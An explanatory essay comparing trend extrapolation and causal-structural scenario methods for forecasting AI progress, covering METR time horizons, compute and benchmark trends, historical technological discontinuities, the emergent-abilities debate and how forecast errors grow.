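# Causal-Structural Scenarios and Trend Extrapolation as Ways to Anticipate AI Progress

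## Two ways to anticipate AI progress

AI forecasting means trying to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Officials use forecasts to set policy, investors use them to choose investments, and laboratories use them to plan research. Many forecasters use trend extrapolation. They take a quantity that has been measured for years, such as the computing power that goes into new models, fit a curve to the measurements and extend it into the future. The causal-structural scenario method, or structural method for short, starts from causes instead. It is a family of methods that predates today's AI and is more common in public planning. The analyst maps the variables and actors that drive AI, records how each influences the others, and derives scenarios from the map.

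A forecast is a claim about what will happen by a stated date, usually with a probability or a range, so that anyone can check it later. *The scenario method* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition of a scenario as "a plausible and often simplified description of how the future might evolve", based on consistent assumptions about the driving forces and their relationships. Scenarios are much harder to grade than forecasts, because a scenario has no probability unless its author adds one, and its failure to come true doesn't prove anyone wrong.

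### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks what AI agents will be able to do at the end of 2028. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.)

To extrapolate, a forecaster needs repeated measurements of the same quantity, made in the same way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has such a series for the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human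 Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If the horizon starts at a 40-hour working week and doubles every D days, it will be 40 × 2^(t/D) hours after t days, so the answer for 2028 depends on D. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 as 196 days. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted a line to the models since 2023 and got 129 days. Carrying each rate forward for two years gives the horizons below. The brackets show the 95 percent interval for each doubling time and the horizons it implies.

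| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | about 530 hours (390 to 910) |
| Since 2023 | 129 days (102 to 154) | about 2,000 hours (1,100 to 5,700) |
| Latest reported rate | 3.6 months | about 4,100 hours |

Malo and colleagues count 2,000 hours as a working year, so at their growth rate agents would complete year-long tasks half the time by late 2028. At the longer series' growth rate, they would reach tasks of about three months by then. The ranges in the top two rows do not overlap. Each range reflects the scatter of the measured models around a line, but not the forecaster's choice of starting year for that line, which here changes the answer by a factor of nearly four. The growth rates in those rows also come from METR's older set of tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*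 warns that readings above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

Working forecasters adjust such numbers by judgment. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the end of that year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. In March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for one new model, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Publishing a number with a range lets other people check the forecast against later evidence, as Cotra did with her own within two months.

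The number also measures performance only on the kinds of tasks tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A horizon of 2,000 hours on software tasks with checkable answers would therefore not show whether an agent can choose a research direction, which is arguably what the person asking about 2028 most wants to know.

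An analyst using the structural method would first list the relevant variables and actors. The variables might include the supply of chips, the money available to buy them, the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, public hostility and the strictness of regulation. The actors would include laboratories, investors and governments. The analyst would then take the items in pairs and ask whether a change in one directly changes the other. More investment buys more computing power, which makes models more capable, and capable models attract investment. Capable models also take over research work, which may make the next models better still. Layoffs or accidents may slow progress by increasing public hostility and bringing restrictions.

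The pathways for 2028 depend on which of these links turn out to be strong. If AI systems take over most AI research, and extra research effort still produces progress, agents could surpass the figures in every row of the table. If they take over the routine parts while chips for experiments stay scarce, growth might stay near the trend, with agents strong at tasks where a computer can check the answer and weak at others. If lenders lend less or governments impose restrictions, growth in computing power stalls and the horizon falls below the trend. These pathways have no dates or probabilities, but each has a condition that observers can watch for.

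Published positions on AI often have this conditional form. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research institute RAND, sorts expert opinion on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. If present designs suffice with more computing power and small improvements, experts in the first group expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. If AGI requires targeted new designs, the expected dates move to the mid-2030s or the 2040s, and if the whole present approach runs into fundamental limits, to the 2050s or later. Another group accepts that capability may come early but expects the economy to change slowly, with transformation in the 2040s or later. These positions are useful as pathways, but the review arrived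 at them by classifying opinions rather than by the structural method, so readers have no scored influences to inspect.

### What the trends measure

Besides the time horizon, people who extrapolate AI progress rely on a few other quantities. One is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures the effort put in, and it has grown with unusual regularity. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, with a narrow interval of 5.1 to 5.5 months. This is nearly a fivefold increase every year. The data come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models and the resources used to build them.

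A *benchmark* measures the output of AI systems by scoring it on a fixed set of tasks. Sarma and colleagues recount that on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020 and several models had passed 86 percent by 2024, when human experts scored roughly 90. At that point a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the top scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish one system from another. The curve of scores then flattens because of the test's limits, so the flattening doesn't show that AI progress has slowed.

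A *scaling law* connects the two sides with a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, data and size. In the simplest form, the error E depends on compute C as E = a × C^(−b), where researchers estimate the constants a and b from many training runs. Each doubling of C then multiplies the error by 2^(−b). If b is 0.05, for illustration, each doubling lowers the error by about 3.4 percent and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 percent. Such formulas have held over several orders of magnitude of compute. They forecast how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, and Sarma and colleagues call the relation between that error and general intelligence unclear. An extrapolator who uses the error to draw conclusions about jobs or scientific research needs a separate account of how they are connected.

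### Two traditions

Extrapolation was planners' usual tool before anyone applied it to AI. According to Cabanes and colleagues, planners in the years just after the Second World War estimated the future by extending past trends in simple, reasoned ways. Gordon Moore gave the best-known technological example in 1965, when he observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year and projected that the doubling would continue for ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling period to two years. Chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for decades, and Moore's law became the standard evidence that an exponential trend can be worth extrapolating. Epoch AI's compute records and METR's time horizons apply the same idea to AI.

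The structural tradition began in 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis to find out whether people could forecast from their beliefs about how future events would affect one another. Their first version was a card game called Future, in which a special die, a set of probabilities and the effects of earlier cards decided which events happened. In the later procedure, experts estimate the probability of each event on its own, then estimate how that probability would change if each of the other events occurred. Gordon recommended using 10 to 40 events, which requires 90 to 1,560 judgments about how one event would affect another.

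Working through the pairs exposes contradictions that are easy to miss in a fluent story. An expert who gives event A a 50 percent chance and event B a 30 percent chance cannot also say that B has a 70 percent chance if A happens, because the chance of both happening would then be 35 percent, more than the expert gave B overall. This arithmetic tests only whether the judgments are consistent, and consistent experts can still be wrong about every link. American intelligence analysts later adopted the technique, often replacing the probabilities with plus and minus signs so that they could include factors like public opinion. This made the method more flexible but its results harder for another team to reproduce.

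A parallel school called *la prospective* developed in France. *Scenario Planning Evolution in Two Parallel Paths* (Ghazinoory, Golkar et al., 2026) traces it to Gaston Berger, who in the 1950s proposed a systematic way of thinking about the future that linked it to present action. Michel Godet developed this approach into formal tools for public policy and strategic planning. He and Duperrin published a cross-impact procedure in 1974, and his other tools include MICMAC, which ranks variables by their influence, and MACTOR, which compares the aims and power of actors.

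Causal-structural scenarios differ from the scenario planning that the oil company Shell made famous, which is the version most people who have heard of scenario planning know. Shell's version grew out of Herman Kahn's work at RAND. In the 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell used written accounts of possible futures to challenge managers' assumptions and start a conversation about strategy. Ghazinoory and colleagues write that the Shell school values interpretation and learning, while the French school values formal analysis. A Shell scenario succeeds if the managers who read it notice something they had taken for granted. A structural scenario must also let another analyst go back to the table of influences, dispute a score and check whether the scenario still holds. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 account of one path from current systems to automated AI research, is closer in form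 to the Shell narratives, whatever calculations accompanied it.

Extrapolation and the structural method have never been fully separate. Cabanes and colleagues place cross-impact analysis in a family called "probabilistic modified trends", where analysts adjust a projected trend for events that might disturb it. Some current hybrid models of AI progress also feed extrapolated trends into a causal model.

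### The RAND comparison

In their review, Sarma and colleagues give the clearest recent account of what each method is suited to. They credit extrapolation with using observable data and note that it has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, as with Moore's law. Several independent trends can also be used to check one another. Measurement is one weakness, because developers may tune their models to a popular benchmark and test questions leak into training data. A more serious objection is that extrapolation assumes continuity and so "cannot predict discontinuities", meaning breakthroughs or plateaus that depart from the established trend. For "qualitative breaks from trend", they recommend scenario planning, simulations of many interacting actors and science fiction, which "may be especially useful" there.

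Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the review from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors checked and revised the text, removing some invented citations, and they describe it as a synthesis of existing literature. Its comparison of methods is probably best read as a fair record of what people in the field tend to believe, and it reports no test of those beliefs.

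The support for the scenario half is thin, consisting of examples from science fiction, such as cyberspace and ubiquitous social media, which novelists imagined before they existed. Anyone can find correct predictions like these by searching a large literature after the event. Without a count of the imagined futures that never arrived, these examples are weak evidence of how often fiction is right, and weaker evidence about influence maps, which are a different method.

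The criticism of extrapolation is stronger, though partly true by construction, since a smooth curve contains no break. Someone using the curve can still get some warning. Sarma and colleagues extended METR's trend and noted that, if the recent acceleration lasted, agents could carry out week-long projects as early as late 2026 or early 2027, which might set off a loop of AI speeding up AI research. METR's November figure of about a working week fit that schedule. The date came from extending the trend, but its importance rested on a causal argument about what such agents could do.

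The claim about discontinuities is therefore a hypothesis that extrapolation gives no warning of breaks and that causal maps do. Either part could be false even if the other is true. Good evidence for the second part would be a structural exercise, finished before a break, that identified the break and the influences leading to it without also listing a dozen other breaks that never happened.

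## What counts as a discontinuity

To test whether extrapolation misses breaks, or whether causal maps catch them, we first have to decide what a break is. A current case shows how much depends on that decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

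If the estimate that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before is right, whether that counts as a discontinuity depends on the definition. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that the company had probably crossed it. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked forecasters about a more than threefold increase in the rate of progress, and 1.9 falls well short of that. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies have developed, counts only leaps of at least ten years' progress, while a year at 1.9 times the old rate puts the index only about 0.9 years ahead.

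For the purpose of AI forecasting, a discontinuity is either a departure from an established trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, or a lasting change in that rate.

### Measuring a break in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now raises it to 800. The increase of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

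For exponential growth, the analyst counts doublings instead. If a quantity with doubling time D rises from A to B, it is ahead of its trend by D × log₂(B/A) minus the time since the last measurement. For example, if a quantity doubles every six months, a fourfold jump is two doublings, or 12 months of progress. If the last measurement was three months earlier, the quantity is nine months ahead of its trend.

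The same fourfold jump would be worth four years in a quantity that doubles every two years. Measuring jumps in years makes it possible to compare very different technologies, such as bridges and explosives, but it gives small numbers for anything that already improves quickly. With a six-month doubling time, a ten-year discontinuity requires a jump of 20 doublings, or roughly a millionfold. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* estimates that even the 2026 leap in AI's hacking ability was only about seven months ahead of trend. A threshold in months makes more sense for AI, and a forecaster can set it by asking how much preparation time a jump would remove. For example, a 12-month jump matters a great deal if a regulator needs a year to write a rule.

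### Four kinds of break

A one-off jump lifts a series above its trend, and growth then continues at about the old rate, so the gap stays the same. With a change of slope, the gap starts at zero and widens. If progress becomes twice as fast, the series is one year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two. For example, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 a year afterwards. Yet no single record was ten years ahead of linear progress across the whole series, so a definition limited to jumps would exclude the arrival of the jet car.

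A jump and a change in slope can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted later data. On three measures the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, an index of machine-learning tasks that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

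A jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart in the first few months. Early in 2026, when METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months, *METR time horizons* listed a return to seven-month doublings by the end of the year as one possible path. The November figure of about 3.6 months shows no sign of that return, so a lasting change looks more likely. Slope matters most for the break that worries many AI researchers, in which AI speeds up AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such a feedback loop does not need a discontinuous jump at any stage.

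Growth can also stop. The Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure to 146.5 metres in about a century. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. AI Impacts' measure does not capture such plateaus. If a century without progress ends with a century's worth of progress in one step, the measure gives zero. A plateau needs the opposite measure, years behind trend. If a quantity used to double every six months but has not changed for 18 months, it is 18 months behind trend and at an eighth of its forecast value. Flat scores on a saturated benchmark do not count as a plateau.

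Finally, institutions or markets can break from their past behaviour while every capability series stays on trend. Sarma and colleagues separate what AI can do from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and events can change either of the last two without any change in capability. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) describes policymakers' alarm over a model although comparable capabilities had existed for some time. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, adds that a capability can follow a straight line and still have a sudden practical effect. A capability can also jump with little practical effect. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, but its owners never filled its holds. An institutional break has no earlier rate of progress to measure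 it against, so a forecaster has to name a datable event, such as a licensing law taking effect or a share index falling by a stated percentage.

### The historical record

To find out how often technologies make abrupt progress, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested cases from friends, Facebook and Quora questions, a public bounty and image searches for steep graphs. The researchers then looked for data, which many of the cases lacked, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. At each data point they extended the previous trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years early the new value had arrived. They called ten years or more "substantial" and a hundred or more "large". A researcher also judged whether each case was "robust", meaning that it departed clearly from an established trend rather than from a noisy or sparse series.

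They found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14.

| Event | What leapt ahead | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
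| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
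| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. This share is a poor estimate for technology in general because the researchers were looking for jumps, and AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate set of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have big discontinuities. It assumes that closer study would confirm a third of those, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent. Its author suspects that this is still too high.

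Both percentages cover long stretches of history. AI Impacts' average is about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, or roughly a 1 percent chance per decade for any one trend. The two AI trends in the collection had no substantial discontinuities. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the deep learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition.

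A forecaster can reasonably start by assuming that any one AI measure is unlikely to jump a century ahead of its trend. The study did not count jumps of six months or two years, so it is much less useful for predicting those. It suggests that changes of slope are fairly common, since 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp one. In 14 of those 15, at least one change of slope coincided with a discontinuity, so a jump may be a sign that faster growth has begun. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

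Some of the jumps were also foreseeable from trends. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Someone who extrapolated both trends and knew this physical requirement could have forecast that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would leap as soon as rockets had the range. This counts against the claim that extrapolation cannot predict discontinuities, at least when the forecaster examines the competing technologies as well as the record itself.

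### How the choice of measure makes or hides a jump

The estimate that the *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of trend depends on the curve used for the trend. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used British warships as a stand-in and assumed linear or exponential growth. The warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

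In AI, the best-known argument over measurement concerns "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, for example, the GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Dozens of tasks showed the same pattern.

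Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created the jumps. Suppose a model gets each token (a piece of its answer) right with probability p, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer of L tokens. The model's accuracy is then roughly p^L, if errors are treated as independent, which they aren't quite. Under this scoring, steady improvement per token looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts accuracy from 0.1 percent to 11 percent, and raising it to 0.95 lifts accuracy to 60 percent.

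They checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, scores on the same outputs improved smoothly with model size, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection, warning that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. They had also found prediction error falling in small models whose scores were still flat.

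Later experiments showed that some jumps remain under a better metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their prediction error with their results on 12 datasets. On four of the harder datasets, the models scored no better than chance until their error fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers rescored two of the four with continuous metrics.

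*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers perhaps the best explanation of why both camps found evidence. The researchers trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. On an addition task, the runs split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, and the two groups stayed separate even under a continuous error measure. But the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size. Most researchers train only one model at each size because of the cost, so they may get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and see a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar randomness during training. Abilities arrived abruptly, at different moments in different runs, and on average sooner in larger models.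 When the researchers copied certain internal patterns from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it, most of the ability appeared early, so the change was real. Their largest model had 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

The choice of metric can create an apparent jump, but it does not explain every jump. Narrow skills are the least safe to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the chance that a model of a given size will have a skill is easier to forecast than the model's score. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, so a smooth gain in accuracy per digit can bring a sudden gain in usefulness. Forecasters should choose a measure that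 fits the question before the results arrive.

### Judging a warning

Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting has few resolved forecasts to learn from, so any comparison of methods has to rely on individual cases. Each case can be judged by the same four criteria, which are whether anyone predicted the break, how far in advance, how specifically, and with how many false alarms.

Naming a break means publishing a description of it before it happens. Lead time is the time from that publication to the start of the break. A change of slope may start long before anyone can confirm it. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026 and dates the acceleration from about October 2025. The assessment came about a year too late to warn of the acceleration itself, though it may still be useful as a warning of what follows.

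A specific warning states the quantity, the direction, the size and the period. METR gave a good example in 2025 when it asked forecasters how likely the rate of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on a range of research tasks by 2027. A warning that AI may surprise everyone gets no credit because it fits any outcome.

False alarms include predicted plateaus that never came, and a good causal theory can produce them. Physicists took the 1957 theory of superconductivity to rule out the effect above about 30 kelvin. Thirty years later, a new material superconducted above 90 kelvin. Misses count as well, because a smooth curve predicts no breaks and so can't produce a false alarm. By contrast, an exercise that lists 20 possible breaks and gets two right has a hit rate of 10 percent, and anyone who acted on the whole list prepared for 18 breaks that didn't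 happen. Readers have to decide whether to prepare for a scenario even when it carries no probability, so a scenario offered as a warning counts as a false alarm once its stated period has passed without the break.

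## How to extrapolate compute and benchmark trends

Extrapolating an AI trend takes seven steps. The forecaster chooses a series, decides which models count as the frontier, takes logarithms, fits a line, tests whether its slope has changed, extends the line and adds an uncertainty interval. The choice of series and frontier models usually affects the forecast more than the arithmetic, which fits in a small spreadsheet.

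### From measurements to a line

The extrapolated series has to measure the quantity being forecast, because measures with similar names can grow at very different rates. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, meaning that they could answer questions that take people that long half the time. This horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The agents METR tests, which can reason in writing and use tools, have horizons of many hours that double several times a year. A forecast of what agents will do at work needs METR's series, while the slower series suits a forecast of how much thinking a model can do without writing it down.

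The frontier usually means the best models available at each date. METR plots each model's horizon against the day its developer announced it. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a figure. Developers also keep some models private, so the public frontier lags behind the real one. If a trend counts only record-setting models, the newest record probably overstates progress a little, because a model is more likely to set a record when its measurement happens to come out high.

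Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With base-2 logarithms, each unit is one doubling, so the slope is the number of doublings per year. Least squares finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Logarithms also measure errors as ratios, so a reading that is double the true value counts the same whether the true value is one minute or ten hours.

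The starting date changed the time-horizon forecast for 2028 nearly fourfold, and it matters for compute too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* recounts that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI's series for 2010 to 2024 gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. Over two years, the shorter doubling time implies 130 times as much compute and the longer one 23 times. Epoch's series starts in 2010 because growth sped up around then, and a line through earlier decades would be flatter still.

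To test for a change of slope, the forecaster fits one line to the series, then two lines split at some date, and compares how well each fit predicts measurements that were held back. Two lines always match the data used to fit them at least as well as one, so a closer match to that data is weak evidence of a change. Trying many split dates makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance.

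### Scores with a ceiling

Extrapolating a test score with a straight line doesn't work, because the score can't exceed 100 percent. MMLU scores rose from 44 to 86 percent in four years, or 10.5 points a year, and two more years at that rate would give 107 percent.

An S-curve avoids this. It rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. To fit one, the forecaster converts each score s, written as a fraction, into the logarithm of its odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). The log-odds have no ceiling, so the forecaster can extend them in a straight line and then convert the result back into a score. For MMLU, the log-odds rose from −0.24 to 1.82 in four years, and two more years at the same pace give 2.84, or a score of about 94 percent. Two data points can't show that the S-shape is right, but the forecast stays below 100 percent. If some of the test's own answers are wrong,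 the real ceiling is lower than 100 percent, and the forecaster should use that ceiling in the formula. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, since guessing among four options earns 25 percent.

An S-curve is much less useful when nobody knows the ceiling. The early part of the curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR says it didn't fit an S-curve to the time horizon for this reason, and because it saw no sign that growth was slowing. Straight-line and hyperbolic growth fitted its 2019 to 2025 data much worse than an exponential did.

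Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it can keep rising after any one of them saturates. The statistical model assigns each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is an S-curve in C. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one connect the two on a single scale. Points on this scale have no everyday meaning, unlike hours of work. A claim that progress has doubled in speed also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

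METR used a version of this index in its assessment of Anthropic. In the LessWrong forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, as METR estimated, the index was previously rising by about 15 points a year.

### How the error grows

The usual interval around a fitted line covers only the uncertainty about where the line runs, and assumes that future values will keep returning to it. Farmer and Lafond dropped that assumption and worked out how quickly errors in forecasts of technology costs should grow in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).

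They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's value starts from the previous year's, moves by an average amount μ (the drift) and then moves again by a random shock n. These shocks accumulate, so if a new process makes solar panels 10 percent cheaper than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also falls by 10 percent. In an ordinary regression, the same surprise would be a temporary deviation, and next year's forecast would return to the old trend line.

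A forecast τ years ahead takes the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. Its error has two parts. One is the sum of the τ shocks still to come. If each has a standard deviation of K, this sum has a variance of τK². The other is the error in the drift, which the forecaster estimated from only m past yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The typical size of the total error is therefore

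K × √(τ + τ²/m)

With six past changes, the forecast error is 1.08K after one year, 2.12K after three and 3.46K after six. At short range, most of the error comes from new shocks and grows with the square root of time. When the forecast covers a longer period than the past record, the error in the drift dominates, and the total grows almost in proportion to time.

Suppose a time horizon has grown by 1.7 doublings a year for six years, with a standard deviation, K, of half a doubling. The central forecast for two years ahead is roughly an elevenfold increase. Because K is also an estimate, the 95 percent interval uses Student's t-distribution. It runs from about 2.5-fold to 45-fold, a range of 18 to 1. The regression on METR's 2019 to 2025 data, also for two years ahead, gave 390 to 910 hours, a range of little more than 2 to 1. The half-doubling is an assumption, but the comparison shows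 how much leaving out future shocks narrows an interval.

Farmer and Lafond estimated the size of such errors by pooling data on 53 technologies. They also allowed for shocks that tend to continue in the same direction, which widens the intervals further. Their method gives probabilities instead of a single line, such as a roughly 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but judge that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting pointless. AI capabilities have no comparable pool of long series, so a forecaster has to guess K from a handful of years of data or borrow it from technologies that may behave differently.

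### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measured time horizons with a suite of 170 tasks. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Most of the others come from a collection called HCAST and take one minute to 30 hours. For example, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data between formats takes 56. Seven research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench take eight hours each. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

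METR timed people on most of its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* draws on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

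Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as before, to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is one half. In the original data, agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which makes β about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed in 80 percent of its attempts at 24-minute tasks and 23 percent at eight-hour tasks.

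The 50 percent success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR regresses the logarithm of h on the release date. The best models' horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and the fitted doubling time is 207 days. METR resamples its task groups, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refits the line each time, which gives an interval of 166 to 240 days. Any one model's horizon is much less certain than the slope of this line, because an easy sample of tasks raises every model's horizon together and barely changes the growth rate.

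### From one hour to forty

Suppose the horizon was one hour in March 2025 and we want to know when it will reach 40 hours, a working week. That takes log₂(40), or about 5.3, doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 40 hours after 37 months, in April 2028, but if it doubles every four months, it will do so after 21 months, in December 2026.

In November 2026, 20 months after the starting date, METR reported a time horizon of about a working week, which implies a doubling every 3.8 months. The forecast based on the faster rate missed by one month, and the one based on the slower rate missed by 17 months. An error in the starting level would have mattered less than the choice of rate. If the true horizon in March 2025 had been only half an hour, the extra doubling would have moved the forecast date by four months at the faster rate or seven months at the slower one.

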